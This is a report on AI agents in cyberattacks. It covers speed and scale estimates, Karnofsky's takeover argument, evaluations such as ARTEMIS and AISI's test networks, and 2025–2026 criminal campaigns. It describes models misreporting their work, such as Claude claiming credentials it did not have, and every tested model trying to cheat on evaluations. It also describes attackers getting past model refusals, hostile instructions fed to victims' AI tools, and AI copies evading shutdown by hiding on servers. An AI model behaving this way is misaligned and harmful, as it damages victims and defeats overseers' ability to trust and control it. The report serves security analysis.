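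### Whole attacks speed up less than single steps

If slow steps limit the pace of an attack, complete attacks should speed up less than the rate of commands does. The few existing comparisons support this. Sam Rubin of Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told reporters about an attack in which agents exploited 50 weaknesses and routes through an organisation in 10 hours. He thought people would have needed a couple of weeks, according to IT Brew. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so the agents were 8 times faster, or about 34 times faster if nights and weekends are counted. The human time is an expert's guess, since nobody carried out the same attack by hand.

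A campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America shows that much of an attack can stay slow even when the attackers use an AI agent. Help Net Security took the details from Kaspersky, which sells security software. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it secured its access and examined the machine within two minutes, then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The agent's steps took about six hours of a campaign that lasted roughly 18 days, so an agent ten times faster would have shortened it by only about five hours.

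But the attackers could probably have skipped the two quiet weeks. Amdahl's law treats the slow share as fixed, but in a real attack much of it comes from habit or choice. Attackers can therefore shorten the delays between steps that some defenders rely on.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave another measure of the human share after a spying group misused its agents. AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to a passage quoted in CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*. These figures can't be used as *p*, because they are a share of the operations and *p* is a share of the time. With *s* at 100, using them as *p* would give an attack only 5 to 9 times faster than by hand. If the people made their decisions quickly, the attack could have sped up far more than that.

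### From one target to hundreds

Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, so it doesn't limit how many jobs an operator can run at once. While one attack waits for a decision, agents can work on fifty others, so the operator's attention becomes the limit. Vapor Panda's campaign reached its 200 or more organisations in 11 days from a single control server, or about 18 a day. If one person ran it for eight hours a day, they had about 26 minutes for each organisation on average.

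*VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's conclusion that parallel agents probably let one operator attack more targets at once than they could manually. The number of successful attacks is less clear. CrowdStrike told reporters that about 140 targets were compromised, including cases where it had only moderate confidence. It confirmed that the attackers took further action inside the networks of nine targets.

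The methods were mostly old. Meyers told Korean reporters that the main threat is the speed and scale of existing attacks (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). Microsoft also found that ARTEX introduces no new techniques (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, 2026). This means that agents have so far mostly raised *N*, the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm.

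Ten times as many attempts may not cause ten times the harm. A gang with little time attacks the victims it expects to pay most. When agents reduce the effort each attempt takes, the gang can add victims who were not worth the trouble before, such as a village dentist. The average damage per success may then fall, even though the danger to the dentist has risen from almost nothing.

Counts of attacks are rising quickly. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, according to The Vanguard USA. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), while attempts against other technologies rose by about 80 per cent. Amazon's count includes attacks by people and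 ordinary scripts, and some of the rise must reflect the spread of AI software worth attacking. CrowdStrike's count depends partly on how hard the company looks for attacks.

### How many copies could run at once?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if they were numerous enough and worked together. He left aside why they might want to.

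His calculation starts from the fact that developing an AI model takes much more computing than running one copy of it. He took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumed an AI that could do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer:

1. Developing the AI takes 10³⁰ elementary calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
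4. A year has about 32 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years.

The developer could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each one.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long development took. If it took a year, the developer's machines could run about 300 million copies. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as many machines, which could run 1.2 billion. If each copy needs ten times the computing that Karnofsky assumed, every figure falls by a factor of ten. He thought Cotra's central assumptions would give an even larger number than his, though at a later date than 2036, the year in his example.

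The total number of AI copies hardly matters for a human-directed attack, because no criminal could afford to run them all. Even a thousand would amount to a very large gang. The total does matter for unsanctioned actions, because any working copy could take one. If 300 million copies each did ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 (again an invented rate) led to a potentially harmful step that nobody asked for, there would be 30,000 such steps a day. Most would presumably be small, and they would be unrelated.

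Karnofsky was worried about a different case, in which the copies pursue one aim together. That assumption is the weakest part of the comparison with a population or an army, because copies that work for millions of different customers add up to a single force only if they share a goal and can coordinate. He assumed both for the sake of argument. He answered the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. His scenario belongs to the worst case, and we can infer little about how likely it is from the attacks measured in 2026.

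### What holds the numbers down

Computing power is the most obvious limit on Karnofsky's total. Running his 300 million copies at once would take about 3 × 10²² calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵, so the copies would need about 30 million of those chips running at their theoretical maximum. The owner couldn't use those chips for other work at the same time, such as serving customers or developing the next model.

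Cost is a much weaker limit on the attacks of 2026. The planning agents in one of Vapor Panda's break-ins read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,400. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that the group may have paid much less by running models on its own machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found large campaigns that cost only a few hundred dollars.

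Some attackers avoid paying for the AI models their agents use. Cybernews's *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* covers a month-long campaign, described by Amazon, in which agents stole the access keys that companies use to pay for AI models, checked that they worked, and used them to fund the search for more keys. The victims' spending limits may have restrained those agents more than the attackers' budget did.

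Running many copies of an agent can partly overcome the limit of having to wait for other people. A fraudster who sends a false invoice may wait two days for the accounts department to read it, and a faster agent cannot shorten that wait. But a thousand copies can wait for a thousand accounts departments at once. The delay postpones the first payment but does not reduce the number of payments in a month.

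Physical steps are harder to multiply when they need something scarce. If a fraud requires someone to collect cash from a bank, a gang with five couriers can complete only as many frauds as those five can collect for, however many agents it runs. Karnofsky expected AI systems to get round such limits by hiring people or operating robots remotely. Both are possible, but adding people or robots takes longer than copying a program.

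Copies also tend to fail in the same way. Suppose ten attackers each have a 30 per cent chance of breaking into a company. If their attempts are independent, at least one will get in about 97 per cent of the time. If the ten are copies of one agent, and whatever stops one stops all of them, the chance remains 30 per cent. For real copies, the chance is probably between these two figures, because the same model can take different routes on different attempts.

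Check Point found something close to this in an ARTEX campaign against cryptocurrency owners, which IT-Online describes in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). The operators set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the operators earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for proof that they had stolen the money, and nobody corrected them. The victims may still have been harmed, since an attacker who fails to steal coins can leave a system open to others.

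Defenders also benefit when agents behave alike. CrowdStrike published a list of folder and account names that ARTEX leaves behind, so a company that searches for them can find traces of the program no matter who used it. But attackers can hide some of these similarities. Microsoft warned that they can vary the network addresses and browser labels their agents show, which defeats filters that check only those.

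## How do AI agents compare with skilled people in tests?

An agent's speed doesn't help an attacker much if the agent can't do the job. The most direct way to measure skill is to give people and agents the same task.

Some early comparisons came from hacking contests. In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box held one in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and did about as well as 403 human teams on simple, one-step problems. People did far better on the last challenges, which took several steps, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a contest with nearly 18,000 human players, in which the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished ahead of about 90 per cent of the teams.

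In a contest, though, the organisers have hidden an answer in every puzzle. On a real network, nobody knows how many weaknesses there are, and much of what a tester examines reveals none.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested people and AI agents on a network in daily use, with about 8,000 machines, at the computer science department of a large research university. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each, gave them student-level accounts and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. Several AI agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, while a researcher watched the agents and could stop them at any time.

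The researchers had built one of the agents, ARTEMIS (a different program from ARTEX), themselves. Its supervising model keeps a to-do list and gives tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which could work at once in this trial. Another component tries to reproduce each weakness before ARTEMIS reports it. When the supervisor marks its work as finished, the program summarises its progress and starts a new session, so it can run for many hours. The researchers ran it for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours.

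Testers earned points for each valid finding based on how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit and how serious it was. For example, exploiting a server that still had its factory password earned 3 points for detection, 3 for exploitation and 8 for critical severity, for a total of 14. A tester who confirmed the weakness without exploiting it lost 0.6 points, a fifth of the exploitation score, instead of gaining 3, and ended with 10.4.

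| Place (of 15) | Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
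| 15 | CyAgent, a research agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of the agent that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and little more than half of its reports were valid. People often quote the second place and the $18 together, as if they belonged to the same version.

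The cheaper version may still have been better value. Over the ten scored hours, it cost about $30 per valid finding, compared with $66 for the second-placed version and $87 for the average professional paid $60 an hour. These averages weight all findings equally and exclude the time spent checking false reports.

The best agent's second place also depends on the scoring. Two professionals each had 13 valid findings, four more than the agent, but one of them came fourth. That person seems to have confirmed most of the weaknesses without exploiting them, which earned few points for difficulty.

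GPT-5 placed seventh, eleventh or last, depending on the software around it. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Two other agents refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals. A test of one agent can therefore badly understate what its model can do when someone else runs it with different software.

ARTEMIS works by typing commands and struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen. Eight of the ten professionals noticed that they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS found the page, looked up known faults in the product, reported some minor ones and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in with default passwords when the server had only sent it back to the login page. The ARTEX agents that mistook a server's reply for stolen money made a similar error.

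Typing commands helped ARTEMIS with one old server, whose web page would not load in modern browsers. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. ARTEMIS was also better at following up leads. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS would start a sub-agent on such a lead at once.

The test favoured both the people and the agents, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and this may have hurt the people more, since the best of them tended to dig deeper after a first success. With ten people and one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS, the ranking could easily have been different. Lin and colleagues designed both the agent and the scoring, and they mention designing a second version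 of the agent after studying how the third-placed professional worked.

On this evidence, the best agents of 2025 were about as good as a strong professional at a short, broad search for weaknesses. But finding a weakness is only part of a break-in, and the 2025 contest suggested that agents did worse on tasks with several steps.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how far agents get in a complete attack. The attacker starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database, which takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the work includes finding weak points, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI estimates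 that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI (2026), AISI's counterpart in the American government, published joint results with AISI in July and updated them in August.

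| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts completed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| July and August | The two most reliable models tested by then | 6 and 7 |
| July and August | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 1 |

Kimi K3's single success matters because the model is open-weight and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

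Finishing six attempts in ten instead of three may take only a little more reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, which they aren't, a model would need a success rate of 96.3 per cent at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4 per cent to finish six. But ten attempts are too few to measure either completion rate well. A model that completes half its attempts on average will complete three or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten.

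AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at roughly $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, though neither finished the attack. Twenty hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,200.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard:

- Nobody defends the network, and it has no defensive software.
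- The attacker pays no penalty for setting off alarms.
- The builders deliberately put a route through the network.
- The attacker doesn't have to get in from outside.

The human figure is also an estimate. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its shorter, separate tasks, but has only a few timings for the longest of these. The Last Ones therefore shows that agents can finish work that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours, but not that they would beat the expert.

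Cheating can also make test results misleading, because a model that exploits a fault in the test environment may seem to have a skill it lacks. AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating in these evaluations tried to cheat.

### A network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with separate sections for office work, management and research. Its machines run software that blocks suspicious programs, and AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

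In December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took the "five hours" reported in headlines. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

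The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier networks. This behaviour is also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's view that a system with a fixed goal should get stuck when it meets something nobody prepared it for. He could reply that a network stays the same while an attacker studies it, whereas people who notice an attack will change their defences.

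Zero Energy doesn't rebut that reply, because nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, switched off one of Windows' built-in protections and left out recent months' security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

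The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results a floor on what the models can do. That is reasonable for the models' skill at breaking in, which better software around them or a larger budget could improve. But their success rate could be lower against real companies, where a security team might shut the agent out in its first hour.

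A second evaluator, Irregular, found less progress at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent in Irregular's evasion tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, scored 51 per cent. So a model can become much better at getting through defences without becoming much better at hiding from defenders.

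### Persuasion and laboratory work

Many crimes depend on persuading people. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations.

This is stronger evidence of an AI advantage than the network simulations provide, because the experts did the same task and the listeners' money was at stake. It is less certain how well the result applies to fraud. Someone asked for a donation has little reason to suspect a trick, while an accounts clerk may have to phone the supplier before paying a changed invoice, however convincing the email was.

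Results are very different for laboratory work. On written tests, models outperform experts with doctorates on biology and chemistry questions, including how to fix a failed experiment, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.

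The main measure was whether a novice completed the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent did (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group (about five). The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

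The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it couldn't rule out a substantial one. It used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the much stronger models of 2026. It also tested AI tools only with beginners, who still had to handle the cells and liquids themselves. It didn't include experts or AI agents running laboratory equipment.

### Does a person plus AI do better than AI alone?

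In a human-directed attack, the greatest danger might come from a skilled person working with agents, or from the agents alone if the person mostly hinders them.

Older research gives some support to the second possibility. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. Adding AI improved the result where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made it worse where the AI was better.

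One likely reason is that a person has to know when to overrule the machine, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task. The losses were mostly in decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and most tested AI that gave advice on a single question. Steering an agent through a long break-in is a rather different task, so the averages can't be applied to it directly.

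In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People working with agents produced more per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. But the experiment had no agents working alone, so it can't show whether the people improved on what the agents would have done by themselves.

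The closest evidence from hacking is a follow-up to the ARTEMIS trial. Lin and colleagues chose four weaknesses that professionals had found and the agent had missed, then gave the $18 version of the agent hints of varying detail. It found each weakness at least once. It mainly struggled to recognise where a weakness might be, and could usually do the rest once it had a good hint. With vague hints, it tended to report something less important on the same machine and move on.

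This suggests that an experienced person could help an agent a good deal with a few words, while barely slowing it down. But the researchers who wrote the hints already knew the answers. A real operator would sometimes send the agent in the wrong direction, and the experiment doesn't show how often the good hints would outweigh the bad ones.

Tests have not yet shown how much the models of late 2026 could help a human attacker. AISI noted that a human steering the agents might have improved their results on Zero Energy, but it did not measure the models' benefit to an attacker, Help Net Security reports. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time there, so human help could only have made it faster or cheaper. Measuring the benefit would require a harder target, preferably one with a live security team, and a comparison of agents alone with professionals directing agents. Adding a group of professionals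 who use AI only as a tool would also test Grace's claim.

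## What have people done with AI agents as their tools?

People have been using AI agents against real victims since at least the summer of 2025. Unlike the tests, these attacks have no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without the agents. The attacks do show which work the attackers gave to the agents, what it cost and, in a few cases, how much damage followed.

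### Spies and extortionists in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it blamed on a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* (2025), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

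People chose the targets and built the system that passed tasks to the agents. They then stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a network to attacking it. The model did the rest, which Anthropic estimated at 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic found that Claude sometimes told its operators it had working passwords when it didn't, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they could not simply trust its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

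Some security specialists doubted the whole account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see the logs and wondered why attackers could get the models to comply so easily when everyone else found them frustrating. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise Intelligence accepted that AI speeds up the work and probably lowers labour costs, but only for a tiny fraction of attackers.

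Tentler's complaint was fair, because outsiders couldn't check the percentage. But researchers have since recovered the session records of several other attackers, in which models did most of the technical work of breaking in. Rudis's "tiny fraction" is also out of date, because some attackers in 2026 had very little skill.

In an earlier case, from July 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025), the agent decided which data to copy, studied the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic thought this work would otherwise have needed a team. The criminal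 may have received far less than he demanded.

### Attackers with little skill

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS described a man who had used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. They could study over 1,000 of his sessions because he had left them on someone else's server. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that many of his instructions were vague requests to look into a target. The agent found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data.

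He had more trouble making money from the data. The agent wrote a report on each successful break-in and estimated what the data was worth, but most of the models' refusals came at this stage. He eventually got a list of suggestions, though nothing in the sessions confirms that he earned anything from them. The agent made up for much of his technical ignorance, but he was still careless enough to ask Claude to edit his CV, which had his full name on it.

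In October, CrowdStrike described four more campaigns that took place between May and August. All four attackers got past the safeguards of commercial models, according to kv.by.

- An attacker who used Spanish and English went after at least 15 health organisations in Argentina, and took passwords and some medical records. Mynavi News (2026) and Infobae's *Hoy el peligro real de la IA no es Terminator* (2026) report that he got into all 15, while kv.by writes only that he attacked them. At least one organisation lost medical records.
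- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese chose more than 20 targets around the world and got into government bodies in two countries. The targets also included private companies in Brazil and the United States.
- An attacker in Indonesia got into several of the country's government domains and some private organisations.
- A Russian-speaking group stole data about business customers from an American supplier of customer-management software. It also broke into a government domain in a country that CrowdStrike did not name.

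The Indonesian attacker had the least technical knowledge of the four. He gave Claude Code 819 "skills", files of instructions for particular tasks, which he had collected mostly from public websites. Sometimes the model stopped trying to get past a defence, and he had to prompt it manually to continue.

His success is good evidence that someone with little training can now break into a government website. Some of the skill he lacked came from whoever wrote the 819 files, so the model didn't supply all of it. People with little skill have borrowed other people's attack programs for decades, but an agent can now pick a suitable method from a large collection and adapt it to the target, which used to require some understanding.

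Two of the four attackers had built elaborate software around their models and the other two used something much simpler, but both approaches worked. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the cost of using the models is the main barrier to more such attacks, ahead of engineering difficulty.

CrowdStrike expects that within 12 months, attackers with little skill will run campaigns on a scale that used to require an organised gang or a state. When it published this forecast, another researcher had already found one person attacking more than a thousand websites.

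### One operator and 1,200 websites

On 19 October 2026, Reuters reported that a Chinese-speaking criminal had used AI agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites since 25 September, and that the agents had got into more than 100. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge could watch the operation because the attacker had left the control panels open to the internet. The attacker used Cairn, a free program that divides a problem among several agents and lets them share results. Its developer has said he didn't design it for attacks.

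The attacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, about as much as a few English sentences. The agents targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, apparently to gain a lasting foothold near their payment systems. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a neglected one and reported getting in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, was impressed. He had assumed that agents would need at least some supervision.

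He estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each successful break-in. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) adds that attempts cost about $5 on average, including those that failed or ended early. The two figures are consistent because about one attempt in ten succeeded. Fagerland thinks the attacker combined Claude Code with an inexpensive model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If so, the attacker used Anthropic's software to run DeepSeek's model.

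A successful break-in took about 23 hours. This makes it possible to estimate how many sites the attacker had under attack at any one time:

**sites under attack at once = sites attempted × hours per site ÷ hours in the campaign**

If every attempt took 23 hours, 1,200 attempts would take 27,600 hours, about 55 times the 504 hours in the three weeks from 25 September to about 16 October. One person would have been attacking about 55 companies at once, around the clock.

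The time spent on failures is uncertain. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* applies the 23 hours to every site, but Reuters gives that figure only for the successes. The table shows how much the difference matters with 100 successes and 1,100 failures.

| Average length of a failed attempt | Total hours of work | Sites under attack at once |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hours, as long as a success | 27,600 | 55 |
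| 6 hours | 8,900 | 18 |
| Almost no time | 2,300 | 5 |

The true figure may well be below 55, since some attempts ended early, but it could be higher if the agents kept trying for days at sites they couldn't break into. Even the lowest estimate, which counts only the successful break-ins, is 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for a person going at the same pace. Including while he slept, the attacker got into another site every five hours on average.

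His reach came from numbers, because the agents were not especially fast. CrowdStrike believes that agents often reach their goal within an hour.

At $5 an attempt and one success in ten, an attacker recovers his computing costs if the average break-in is worth more than $50 to him. He also has other expenses and risks prison, but a small online shop could easily be worth that much.

How much harm he did is much less certain. The farm machinery maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The household appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the attacker had got into a separate site containing only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took from anyone. In the formula for expected harm, *N* is therefore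 large and *p* is about 8 per cent, but there is no reliable figure for *D*.

### Confirmed thefts of personal data

Other campaigns in 2026 did cause confirmed losses. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. NDTV reports that in September Gambit documented a series of attacks by AI agents on 25 companies, in which the thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

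From late September to early October, someone used ARTEX and Claude against South Korean financial companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacks reportedly affected 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. The attacker mainly used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into particular services. He also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data.

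The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) reports attacks on at least nine banks in the same period. CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed how many organisations this attacker reached, so we can't attribute the attacks on all nine to him. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that he speaks Chinese and wanted money.

Established gangs have also started using agents. CyberCartel, active since at least 2012, used agents based on Claude, Grok and a Chinese model to attack more than 400 organisations in Latin America, according to research by the company Straiker. The Geek's *CyberCartel использовала Claude и Grok для атак на более чем 400 организаций* reports that the gang stole passwords and customer data and got into bank accounts, with little human involvement. The Geek got the story through two other outlets. It's unclear how many of the organisations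 suffered a loss.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. This may be the largest theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used AI in the theft. Binance's preliminary findings of 3 November did mention AI, and "AI tool" went into many of the headlines. But the tool belonged to Binance. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) give the main steps:

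1. In June, an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the thieves had learned about his role and his colleagues.
2. In September, the thieves interviewed another engineer for an invented job and gave him a test assignment with malicious code in it.
3. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines.
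4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to start the theft.

AI therefore appears twice, as the bait in June and as a way to get from one computer to the next in October. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", as quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). It is unclear whether the tool carried out steps on the thieves' orders or only had access that they could use. There is no good evidence that they directed AI agents of their own.

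In 2025, attackers fed malicious instructions to victims' legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, according to CrowdStrike.

The thieves moved 233 million units of one currency out of five wallets in four minutes, according to Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026). Preparing the theft took more than four months and depended on deceiving two people. Binance says it also blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks during the year.

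Unlike the campaign against 1,200 websites, this involved few attempts, and the one that worked did enormous damage. Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving a loss of roughly $3.5 billion. The 100 break-ins at online shops would have to cost their victims an average of $35 million each to match that.

### How common are such attacks?

Nobody has a full count. The figures quoted most often come from CrowdStrike, and they measure different things.

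CrowdStrike reported that attacks by groups known to use AI rose by 89 per cent in 2025. The figure counts these attacks regardless of how much AI contributed to each one. In the same research, CrowdStrike also found criminals using AI agents, but not yet at scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions*.

In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the total number of break-ins had risen by only about 4 per cent over the past year, compared with 27 per cent in its previous report. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) points out that between the two reports the company began counting automated attacks as well as those by a person at a keyboard. If it didn't recount the previous year to include automated attacks, attacks by hand may have fallen.

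The 89 and 4 per cent figures cover different periods, but the contrast suggests that many attackers used AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and that the number of attacks rose much less than the use of AI.

People also made more use of methods that need no agents. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) reports that break-ins that began with a phone call from a fake IT helpdesk rose by 134 per cent between 2024 and 2025. There were twice as many in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months.

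Attacks by agents seem to have become much more common in the autumn, when CrowdStrike's monthly count almost tripled from September to October. Nicole gives an earlier figure of 26 attackers using agents in the 30 days before early September, but it can't be compared with CrowdStrike's monthly counts because it counts attackers instead of attacks.

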